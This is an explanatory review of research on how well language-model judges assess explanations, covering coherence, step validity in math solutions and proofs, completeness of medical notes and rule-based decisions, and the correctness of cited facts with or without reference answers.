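Chan and colleagues first tested this ability on pairs of sentences that 100 people had labeled. The judge always chose the same label as most people when at least 90% of them agreed, and did so 94% of the time when at least 80% agreed. On the full set, which includes many pairs that divided people, it chose the most common label only 75% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a generally stronger model, did slightly worse. Judges can evidently spot a clear contradiction between two sentences, and many of their remaining errors are on pairs that people also disagree about.

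Two of the authors then rated 104 of the explanations. The judge's verdicts on success agreed with theirs at kappas of 0.374 and 0.392, while the two raters agreed with each other at 0.427. A judge can hardly be expected to agree with people much more than they agree with each other. The two raters gave the same verdict on 79 explanations, and the judge matched them on 82% of these. A judge that rejected everything would have matched them on 78%, because they had rejected 62 of the 79. The judge accepted 21 of the 79, including nine that both raters had rejected. These verdicts combine coherence with effectiveness, so they don't show how well the judge did on coherence alone.

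When Chan and colleagues replaced Gemma-4-31B with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the share of explanations that passed as coherent fell for all 13 models that had written them, in one case from 82% to 68%. Some of the statement pairs also changed, but that is unlikely to account for a drop in every case.

Another of their tests shows that a coherent explanation can still fail. They collected explanations that reused words from both statements without resolving anything, some written by a model and some they wrote by hand. Gemma-4-31B judged more than 99% of these coherent, which was correct because an empty remark contradicts nothing. It accepted only 2% of the model-written explanations and 6% of the handwritten ones as successful.

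### A coherent passage with an invalid step

An explanation can also be coherent and wrong. Take this answer to a customer who wants to know what a jacket will cost:

> The shop raised the $80 price by 25% in May. In the June sale it takes 20% off the new price. The rise was 5 percentage points larger than the cut, so the sale price is 5% above the original. You will pay $84.

The sentences are clear, each one connects to the one before, and none openly contradicts another. But the third sentence doesn't follow from the first two. The 25% applies to $80 and the 20% applies to $100, so the sale price is $80. A judge that checks only how well the sentences fit together will pass the passage, because finding the mistake requires calculating the price.

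Comparing the final answer with the correct one would catch this mistake, but not every mistake of this kind. If the third sentence were "A rise and a later cut always cancel out," the explanation would reach the right price of $80 through an invalid step.

### Replacing one step in a correct solution

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether judges notice such steps. They selected 450 solutions from PRM800K, a public collection of math solutions written by language models, in which people have labeled every step. Each selected solution had at least five steps, all labeled correct, and the median solution had 13.

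In each solution, Mittal and Arike picked one step at random, avoiding the beginning and the end. A language model then rewrote that step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the step before. It might change "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", or "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same, so Mittal and Arike knew exactly where the error was.

They call the property that this tests "causality" and treat it as one part of faithfulness. It is really step validity, because the judge compares a step with the text before it, and nothing in the test depends on how the model that wrote the solution reached its answer. (A separate experiment, which deletes steps, concerns completeness.)

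Mittal and Arike ran two versions of the test. In the first, the judge read the solution up to the replaced step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and gave the number of the first bad step, or reported that there was none. They also ran both versions on the original solutions to count how often the judge flagged a sound step or solution as flawed.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
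| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One step at a time** | | | |
| Flags the replaced step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flags the original, correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solution** | | | |
| Reports an error in the altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Names the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reports an error in the original, correct solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but partly because it objected to so many steps overall. For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is (1 + detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2. On single steps, this gives 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.91 for o4-mini. On whole solutions, it gives only 0.67 to 0.77. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89% of the flawed solutions, but also in 55% of those labeled perfect. A few of those could be real mistakes that the human labelers missed,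 but surely not most of them.

The judges were even worse at locating the error. When they reported one, they were within two steps of the right place 76% to 81% of the time. When they missed, they tended to choose a step that was too early. Mittal and Arike think the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious, before reaching the real error.

The errors o4-mini missed were mostly in words. It caught 93% of the edits that changed only a number and 95% of those that changed only an operator, such as a plus sign. It caught 81% of the rewrites that changed more of the wording but kept the topic, though there were only 37 of these. The steps it wrongly accepted contained far fewer mathematical symbols, and it tended to comment that a step "directly follows" without checking it. This is a concern for judging other kinds of explanation, such as loan letters and medical explanations, which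 are nearly all words.

Mittal and Arike's test used one prompt per task, and a better prompt might help the judges. A language model wrote the bad steps. Some of these may be easy to spot from their style, and others may still follow from what came before, in which case the judge was right to accept them. The judges are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models would probably do better.

### Errors that models make by themselves

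Planted errors have a known position, but they may not resemble the errors that models make. ProcessBench, a test that Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, uses naturally occurring errors. The judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that the whole solution is correct, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The problems come from four collections, listed in *GPRM* (2026), and range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

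The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A judge that passes everything has an F1 of 0, not the 0.5 that an ordinary average would give it. Applied to Mittal and Arike's results for whole solutions, the formula gives 0.51 for GPT-4.1, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.64 for o4-mini.

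Many of the judges researchers test this way are process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. One method predicts the probability that the solution is still correct after each step and takes the first step where that probability falls below 0.5 as the error. These models need good training labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that the best model in its comparison on ProcessBench had extra training on large numbers of labeled steps, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1.

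*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder test of the same ability. Its problems come from recent olympiads, and most have no single final answer to compare with. The solutions come from the strongest models of the time, whose mistakes can be subtle. It also applies a stricter rule, under which a step that rests on a mistake counts as a mistake. In the jacket example, the last sentence follows from the third, because 5% more than $80 is $84, so only the third is invalid by the definition of step validity. *Hard2Verify* would mark both as wrong. Scores from tests with different rules are therefore not directly comparable, and a judge's instructions need to state which rule applies.

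### Grading whole proofs

A mathematical proof explains why a statement is true, and a single invalid step can ruin it. Grading proofs is therefore a demanding test of whether a judge model can tell if each step follows, especially without a reference solution.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and introduced errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points under the marking scheme, such as applying a lemma without justification. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

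The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Judges that had a reference solution and the marking scheme stayed below 0.70. The best judge without either reached 0.53.

A reference solution contains no information about whether a step in another proof follows, and a capable enough judge could in principle work that out from the proof alone. But Ospanov and colleagues point out that a judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself before it can grade the attempt, so the reference makes up for a lack of ability. No judge, however capable, can deduce from a proof how many points the organizers give for each part, so it needs the marking scheme for that. Some of the drop to 0.53 may therefore reflect disagreement about points, even where the judge found the errors.

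Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts when they weren't given the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the solution and made things up. Many judges were also too generous. Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, three of the four judges that Ospanov and colleagues studied most closely gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average.

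The results look better when the judge has a reference and only has to decide whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested five judges on 200 olympiad proofs, counting a human grade of 6 or 7 as a pass. The judges matched the human verdict on 80% to 88% of the proofs. A judge that failed every proof would have matched on 71.5%, the share that people failed. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.57 to 0.72.

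GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel reports that Naik and colleagues studied cheap judges without references and found them about 10% less accurate than the leading models of the time. This fits the idea that a reference substitutes for ability, so that a stronger model has an advantage only when the judge has no correct proof to compare with and must do the mathematics itself.

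### How far better methods close the gap

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what a judge can do today. Judges can keep getting better at checking whether each step follows, because all the information they need is in the text. But a stronger general-purpose model isn't always a better judge. In Mittal and Arike's test, o4-mini, a compact model trained for reasoning, did better than GPT-4.1, a larger general-purpose model.

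A second option is to give the same judge more attempts. In Ospanov and colleagues' test, taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement with experts by about 5% over a single grade. Another method improved agreement more. The judge first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly rates how fair a justification is, using most of its attempts on the grades that look most promising or that it has examined least. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.50 at best to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so a reference-free judge can't use it.

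Several different judge models can also vote on a proof. Grayzel had three cheap models grade 1,000 proofs. When at least two had to pass a proof, the group accepted 91% of the good proofs and about 16% of the bad ones (calculated from the reported precision). When all three had to pass it, the group accepted 78% of the good proofs and 7% of the bad ones. Requiring unanimity is sensible when accepting a bad proof would do serious harm. Even with unanimity, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. Grayzel warns that agreeing with human graders is not the same as certifying a proof.

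The judges in Mittal and Arike's test were much better at judging a single step than at finding the bad one in a whole solution, but when each step is checked in a separate call, false alarms add up over many steps. At its rates from that test, o4-mini would catch the bad step in a 13-step solution with one bad step 92% of the time, but it would also flag about 1.2 of the 12 good ones on average. If errors on different steps are independent, a judge needs a false alarm rate of about 0.4% per step to pass 95% of correct 13-step solutions, and the lowest rate in the test was 10.4%.

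Formal proof checkers remove this problem for anything people or models can express in a formal language. Proof assistants such as Lean contain a small program, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, however persuasive the wording, and gives the same result every time. A judge that writes and runs a short calculation gets some of the same benefit. For example, one line of arithmetic would expose the mistake about the jacket.

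Most explanations are in ordinary prose, though, so someone has to translate them first. Mathematics and exact rules, such as the lender's 43% limit, translate well, but a claim that a hotel review sounds fake because it is so positive does not. Translation errors can also go undetected, because the kernel checks only whether each step follows from the formal assumptions. If a translator entered "the sale price is 5% above the original" as a given fact, Lean would accept that the jacket costs $84.

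## Completeness: noticing what an explanation leaves out

A chain of valid steps can still leave out a reason that the conclusion needs. The loan letter does this by not mentioning guarantors. A judge model can check an invalid step because the step is on the page, but to find a missing reason, it has to work out from the policy and the file what the letter should contain, and then notice what isn't there.

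Much of what a text leaves out doesn't matter. The letter doesn't state that 48 is 5 more than 43, which no reader needs to be told. It also omits the point about guarantors, which matters because the refusal depends on it. Leaving out the postcode is a failure of faithfulness rather than completeness, because postcodes play no role in the policy.

### Missing text is harder to notice than added text

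Language models can miss a gap even when they have the original text to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and code changes from which about a tenth of the lines or numbers had been deleted. The models were given both versions and asked to list what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, a score that combines the share of missing items it listed with the share of its listed items that were really missing. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems and code, the three models they tested found them with an F1 of at least 86%.

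Fu and colleagues suspect that these models miss gaps because they process each word by drawing on information from other words, and a gap has no word to draw on. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this account. A judge can't use such markers, because placing them requires knowing where the gaps are. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better at spotting a deleted line of poetry.

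A judge rarely has an intact original to compare an explanation with, so a test on medical notes is closer to its real task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) started with notes they had checked against transcripts of the consultations and repaired. They made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact, such as an allergy in the case of removal. The judge read the transcript and a single note. They measured its performance with a version of AUROC that compares each flawed copy only with its own intact original.

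Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised scores on missing facts by only about 0.05. A judge from a second model family showed the same pattern.

These judges had the necessary information in the transcript, but Fox and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning. Allowing it raised one judge's score on missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67. Human reviewers may not have the same trouble with omissions. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as plain errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

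### Deleting steps from a solution

Mittal and Arike ran a similar test on the 450 correct mathematical solutions they used to study invalid steps. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, chosen at random. Three judges then rated what was left from 0 (none of the reasoning is present) to 4 (all of it is), with 3 meaning that most of the relevant steps are there.

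| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average scores were still around 3, and every judge gave more than half of the solutions a 3 or a 4.

That result is less bad than it sounds. The median solution had 13 steps, eight of which counted as the middle, so deleting 70% of those removed six. The judge still saw the other seven, including the first three and the last two. Some of the deleted steps were probably dispensable, too. Human annotators had marked each one as advancing the solution, but a step can do that and still be easy to fill in, such as expanding a bracket. Random deletion removes both dispensable and crucial steps, so it isn't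 obvious what the right score would be.

To get a standard of comparison, Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 score the shortened solutions again with the full solution and a list of the deleted steps in view. Its scores were 0.35 to 0.95 points lower on average than before, on the same scale. But a list of deleted steps can also lead a model to mark a solution down, so these reference scores may be too harsh, and no person scored the solutions.

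The order of the scores is better evidence, since a reference that scores every solution too low still ranks them correctly. At 70% deletion, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At 10%, none was above about 0.15, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 95% of the solutions full marks. A five-point scale on which most scores are 3 or 4 can't rank solutions very informatively. The judges do react to large gaps, since their average scores fall steadily as more steps are deleted, but the scores are little help in identifying which solutions have those gaps.

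The prompt may also have affected the results, because it asked whether the text contained all the reasoning the model needed to produce its answer, which is partly a question about faithfulness.

### A rejected claim and a missing waiver

Mathematical solutions don't come with a list of the steps they must contain. Decisions under written rules nearly do, because the rules name the conditions. Suppose an insurer has two rules. A customer must file a claim within 30 days of the loss, unless the insurer has waived the deadline in writing. The loss must also be due to fire or theft. One customer files after 45 days, has a letter waiving the deadline, and claims for flood damage. The explanation reads:

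> You filed your claim 45 days after the loss. Our rules allow 30 days, so we have rejected it.

The rejection is right, because the policy doesn't cover floods. Both stated facts are also true. But the explanation leaves out the waiver, and because of the waiver, the deadline is not a reason to reject the claim.

RGDT-Bench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that includes a case like this one, applies five checks to an explanation:

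| Check | What it requires | The insurer's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule use | Each judgment relies on the rules that govern it | Fails: ignores the exception for waivers |
| Condition | Every required judgment appears and is right | Fails: wrong about the deadline, silent about the cause of the loss |
| Evidence | The facts of the case support each judgment | Fails: doesn't use the waiver letter |
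| Aggregation | All the required conditions enter the decision, combined as the rules prescribe | Fails: uses one condition out of two |
| Outcome | The decision is correct | Passes |

An explanation counts as complete only if it passes all five against at least one reference, which lists the judgments and the support for them.

This is a strict standard. Suppose the insurer had written only that the policy covers fire and theft and that this was a flood. That explanation also omits the waiver, but the cause of the loss is enough to reject the claim. RGDT-Bench would still mark it incomplete if the reference required a judgment on both conditions. In a real example from the benchmark, a model correctly assessed all three conditions of a contract question and then based its negative answer on the one that was not met, as the rules allowed. Its explanation failed the aggregation check because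 the final step left out the other two.

### How often correct answers have incomplete grounds

Zhao and colleagues collected 452 cases on policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. They added misleading passages or longer documents to some versions of a case. Six models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families wrote 16 responses to each version, 86,784 in total.

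A language model and an ordinary program then split the labeling. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each chain of thought and listed the claims in it: which rules it used, what it concluded about each condition, what evidence it gave and how it reached the decision. The model had instructions not to fill gaps or correct mistakes, and it didn't see the reference. The program then compared the list with the reference. This split makes it harder for a model to supply a missing reason itself and then give the explanation credit for it.

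On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete grounds, ranging from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for the smallest DeepSeek model. Dropping the aggregation check lowered the average only to 35.7%, but the condition check remained, so an explanation that stopped at the first decisive reason could still fail.

Such short explanations don't seem to account for most of the failures. Among 4,187 correct answers with incomplete grounds, 391 left out a required judgment, while 1,237 got one wrong. The most common problem, in 44.5% of cases, was a judgment that didn't use the rule it depended on. "Incomplete" therefore includes a good deal of bad reasoning as well as omissions. The prompts didn't always ask for exhaustive reasoning, so some models may have left out things they would have included if asked.

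### Correct answers hide the gaps

Zhao and colleagues gave the responses to fourteen judge models and three reward models. These evaluators read the rules, the facts, the chain of thought and the decision, but not the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest AUROC on the whole test set, at 0.702, but only 0.534 on the responses with correct answers.

The composition of the test set explains how this can happen. It contains 1,782 complete responses, 938 that are correct but incomplete, and 844 with wrong answers. A wrong answer always counts as incomplete because it fails the outcome check. Now imagine a judge that knows whether each answer is right and nothing else. It ranks every complete response above every wrong one, and it has to guess between complete responses and those that are correct but incomplete. Its AUROC on the whole set is

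(844 × 1 + 938 × 0.5) / 1,782 = 0.74

and on the correct answers alone it is 0.5. This imaginary judge knows nothing about completeness, yet on the whole set it would do slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. (The comparison is approximate, because the published scores give the four subjects equal weight.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores are what we would expect if it judged completeness by whether the answer is correct. They don't prove that it ignores the reasoning, since wrong answers may also come with more obvious gaps. Either way, a developer who tests a completeness judge on a mix of right and wrong answers may be measuring whether it can spot wrong answers.

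None of the other evaluators did well on the correct answers. Their scores ranged from 0.490 for GLM-5.2 to 0.577 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The test set comes from only 90 cases, so the order of the models probably means little.

The evaluators had the rules and the facts, so in principle they could have worked out what each explanation needed. Part of the problem was their instructions. The fourteen judge models had instructions to allow harmless omissions, but explanations with such omissions were still labelled incomplete. A judge that sensibly accepted the short explanation about the flood would therefore have lost marks. The three reward models had no instructions about completeness.

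### Training a judge on completeness labels

One remedy is to show a model many labeled examples. Zhao and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen3.5-9B on the same 11,856 responses. One learned to predict whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the grounds were complete. On new cases with correct answers, the correctness model had an AUROC of 0.589 and the completeness model 0.692. The completeness model did better on all four subjects.

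An AUROC of 0.692 still leaves many errors. At the pass mark that Zhao and colleagues chose using separate data, the model trained on completeness caught 34% of the incomplete explanations among correct answers and passed 84% of the complete ones. The other model caught 21% of the incomplete ones. Part of the improvement may come from learning this benchmark's requirements, which the judge models had no chance to do. The same six writers wrote the new cases on the same four subjects, so it isn't clear how well the training would carry over to, say, loan letters.

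Zhao and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses:

| How the response was chosen | Complete grounds | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 51.0% | 72.6% |
| Model trained on correctness | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Model trained on completeness | 60.7% | 82.5% |
| Best possible choice | 76.4% | 89.6% |

Most of the gain in completeness came from avoiding wrong answers, which a model trained on correctness can also do. Training on completeness added 1.2 percentage points.

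Errors in the labels limit how high any of these scores could go. The automatic labels agreed with human reviewers on 84.2% of 360 responses. Reviewers confirmed 92.7% of the "complete" labels, but the published figures imply that they overturned roughly a quarter of the "incomplete" ones. The true share of correct answers with incomplete grounds may therefore be lower than 40.2%.

The same figures give a rough ceiling for AUROC. A judge that always agreed with the reviewers would pass about 93% of the responses labeled complete and 24% of those labeled incomplete, for an AUROC of about 0.84. The ceiling is probably lower for correct answers alone, because wrong answers are easy to label. Compared with this ceiling, 0.692 looks somewhat better, but label errors can't explain a score as low as 0.534. The review also didn't test whether the standard is reasonable, since the reviewers applied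 the same reference.

### Giving the judge a checklist

Another remedy is to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of things to look for. Fox and colleagues tried this on the medical notes. They had a model list the important facts in the transcript without access to the note, then check in separate calls whether the note included each fact. This raised the score on missing facts to 0.79, while their best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on the same notes.

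When the judge received a similar list but still gave one overall score, its result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Most of the method's improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. The method resembles the way Fox and colleagues built their test, which could have inflated its result, but a cruder procedure with different prompts did about as well.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of their information. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing allergy barely changed the average. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and those with an omission contained 92.9%. Fox and colleagues did better by flagging a note if any critical fact was missing. This rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them, and gave it room to reason, caught 36.9%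 and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. But it returned only a score, while the longer method named the missing fact.

Both methods raised many more false alarms on notes from commercial products (22% and 44%), although some of those notes may have had real gaps that the human-designed checks missed.

A judge that checks which facts are present is also worse at catching false ones, since an invented symptom doesn't remove anything from the list. The longer method scored only 0.66 on added or altered facts, so it needs a separate judge for accuracy.

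A patient's question to a chatbot doesn't supply a definite set of facts to list, as the transcript did for these methods. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three judges whether medical answers left out anything important, and compared their verdicts with clinicians' assessments. Apart from one circular comparison, AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. On one of the two datasets, judges using checklists that a model wrote for each question scored 0.50 or 0.51. On the other, judges using clinicians' checklists scored 0.85 to 0.93, but this comparison was circular because the labels came from a model applying the same checklists.

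DeLucia and colleagues found that even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted one about conditions such as preeclampsia. Adding examples to the prompt made judges flag many more answers without making them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The judges were fairly small or old models. A stronger one would know more medicine but might still disagree with clinicians about what a patient needs to hear.

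A checklist written by a model can itself have gaps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out the words in a short list that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at writing out the full set. When they reviewed finished sets, they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, so having a model review its own checklist is a weak safeguard. Giving GPT-5.1 room to reason almost eliminated the difference between judging and listing when the rule was exact, but reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for programs from a prose description.

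*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of invented claims in medical answers, concludes that adding criteria to a checklist helps only if they separate good answers from bad ones. Criteria written for the particular question seem more promising than a longer checklist. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), they helped a judge tell a good answer from a slightly damaged copy, though the judge still preferred the good one outright less than 40% of the time.

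A lender has an easier task, because its policy is written down. For the loan letter, the list would include the applicant's debt ratio, the 43% limit and the lack of a guarantor, and a judge could check for each. Someone would still have to decide whether to include the deposit. The other items are enough to justify the refusal, but the applicant would surely want to know about the deposit too.

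## Correctness of cited facts and sources

An explanation can cover everything on a judge's checklist and still get the facts wrong. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether she can get a city grant to insulate her loft. The chatbot replies that households earning less than $36,000 qualify and cites the city's eligibility page. The real limit might be lower. The page might not exist, or might give a different figure. The chatbot might also have answered from memory and looked for a page to cite afterwards.

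### Four separate checks

| Check | What would settle it | Can the judge's memory help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is true | A reliable record of the fact | Yes, if the judge learned the fact in training |
| The source exists | Looking it up | Yes, for well-known sources |
| The source supports the claim | Reading the source | Rarely |
| The answer came from the source | Experiments on the chatbot | No |

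An explanation can pass any one of these checks and fail another. If the city lowered the limit last week and forgot to update its website, the page supports a false claim. If the chatbot gives the right figure but links to the city's home page, the claim is true but the source doesn't support it. Faithfulness is whether the answer came from the source, and a judge can't determine that from the page, even if the page gives the right figure.

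A judge cannot settle any of the four from the text of the reply alone. A contradiction within the text proves that something in it is wrong, but few factual errors show up that way. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge that could not see the source a program that looks for contradictions within an answer. The judge then wrongly reported errors less often, but the share of human-marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

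### Checking a fact from memory

A judge with no reference or source has to recall a fact such as the income limit, or redo work such as a calculation. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes this with a simple model, which assumes that the judge forms its own answer independently of the one it is grading and that its verdict depends on whether the two agree. The model applies only to questions with a single correct answer.

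Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right. Let m be the probability that, when the judge and the explained model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)m. For a judge that answers only yes or no, this gives

AUROC = (1 + c − (1 − c)m) / 2

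A judge that knows the answer to half the questions and rarely shares the other model's mistakes (m = 0.2) has an AUROC of 0.70. If the two models usually make the same mistakes (m = 0.8), the AUROC drops to 0.55. Language models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

The assumption that the judge forms its answer independently is often false. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small open models judge a small model's answers to school math problems. Without a reference answer, three judges from different model families, including the model that wrote the answers, each accepted between 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. All three accepted the same 44%, compared with the 24% expected if their errors were independent (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76), so requiring a unanimous vote helped less than it would have with independent errors.

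Telling a judge to redo the calculation and compare the results didn't help much either. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, that rate fell to 1.2%. Evidently the judge could do the math but tended to accept whatever answer it was given.

If a judge really answers independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% in this test. This protection is weaker on hard questions, where the judge's error rate is higher. The method is also difficult to apply to a long explanation, which has no short final answer to match.

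When a judge model lacks the correct answer, its instructions seem to influence which kind of mistake it makes. Judges asked for a rating tend to score too high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale. Judges asked to look for errors can wrongly flag many correct statements. In Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences containing errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the article cut the share of correct sentences it flagged to 31%.

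Another of their results suggests that a judge's own guess can lead it to reject correct answers. On short factual questions, a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The question contains no evidence about the answer, but it may have prompted the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different. This explanation is tentative because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

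### Judges with and without a reference answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge model is more likely to misgrade answers to questions it cannot answer correctly itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. Another 40 questions, on math and reasoning, came from the public benchmark MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded every answer.

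In one task, the judge was given a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table shows the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between each judge's choices and the human grades, separately for questions the judge itself had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | No reference, judge knew the answer | No reference, judge didn't | Human reference, judge knew the answer | Human reference, judge didn't |
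| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all five judges did much worse at grading questions they couldn't answer. With a human reference, GPT-4o's agreement on those questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so its poor grading came mostly from not knowing the answers rather than from the questions being harder to grade.

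Picking the right answer from a pair is also easier than the usual task of grading one answer. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference answer, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't.

A judge that writes its own reference still chooses poorly on questions it can't answer. Writing one improved GPT-4o's choices on questions it could answer (from 0.78 to 0.86) but, if anything, made them worse on the others (from 0.30 to 0.16).

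The judges in this test date from 2024, and today's strongest models could surely answer more of the questions. Stronger judges help with grading explanations of well-known facts, but they help less when a developer grades its newest model on questions at the edge of that model's ability, because a judge of similar ability will fail many of the same questions.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same problem in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people also graded, these changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

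A reference has to be correct, though. MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4 for its math and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They also tested references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with people was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference copied from an unrelated question did not cause a similar drop, presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant.

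Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues gave one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, different combinations of source and reference on two tasks. Its balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was:

| What the judge could compare with | News summaries | Short factual answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
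| A correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For judging short answers, the reference was the most useful information, though partly for the trivial reason that a correct answer repeats it. For judging summaries, the reference didn't help on its own and made the judge less accurate when given with the article. The judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference as an error, even though two good summaries of an article can select different facts.

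Most explanations resemble summaries more than short answers, so a judge that compares the chatbot's reply with a good explanation of the grant written in advance may penalize true statements that the prewritten one leaves out. For checking facts, it is better to give the judge the city's own page.

### Invented references and confident details

A judge that can't look anything up may take a citation as a sign of quality, which researchers call authority bias. A team led by Chen reported in 2024 that judges gave credit for references whether or not they were relevant. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested for the same bias with citations to invented books. A language model made up an author, a year, a title that matched the topic and a page number, all in the format of a real citation.

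One attempt to exploit the bias failed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real references from reputable sources to the ends of responses, but GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't rise. The judge often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score because of them. These were general references on a broad topic, which are easier to dismiss than a made-up page number attached to a particular claim.

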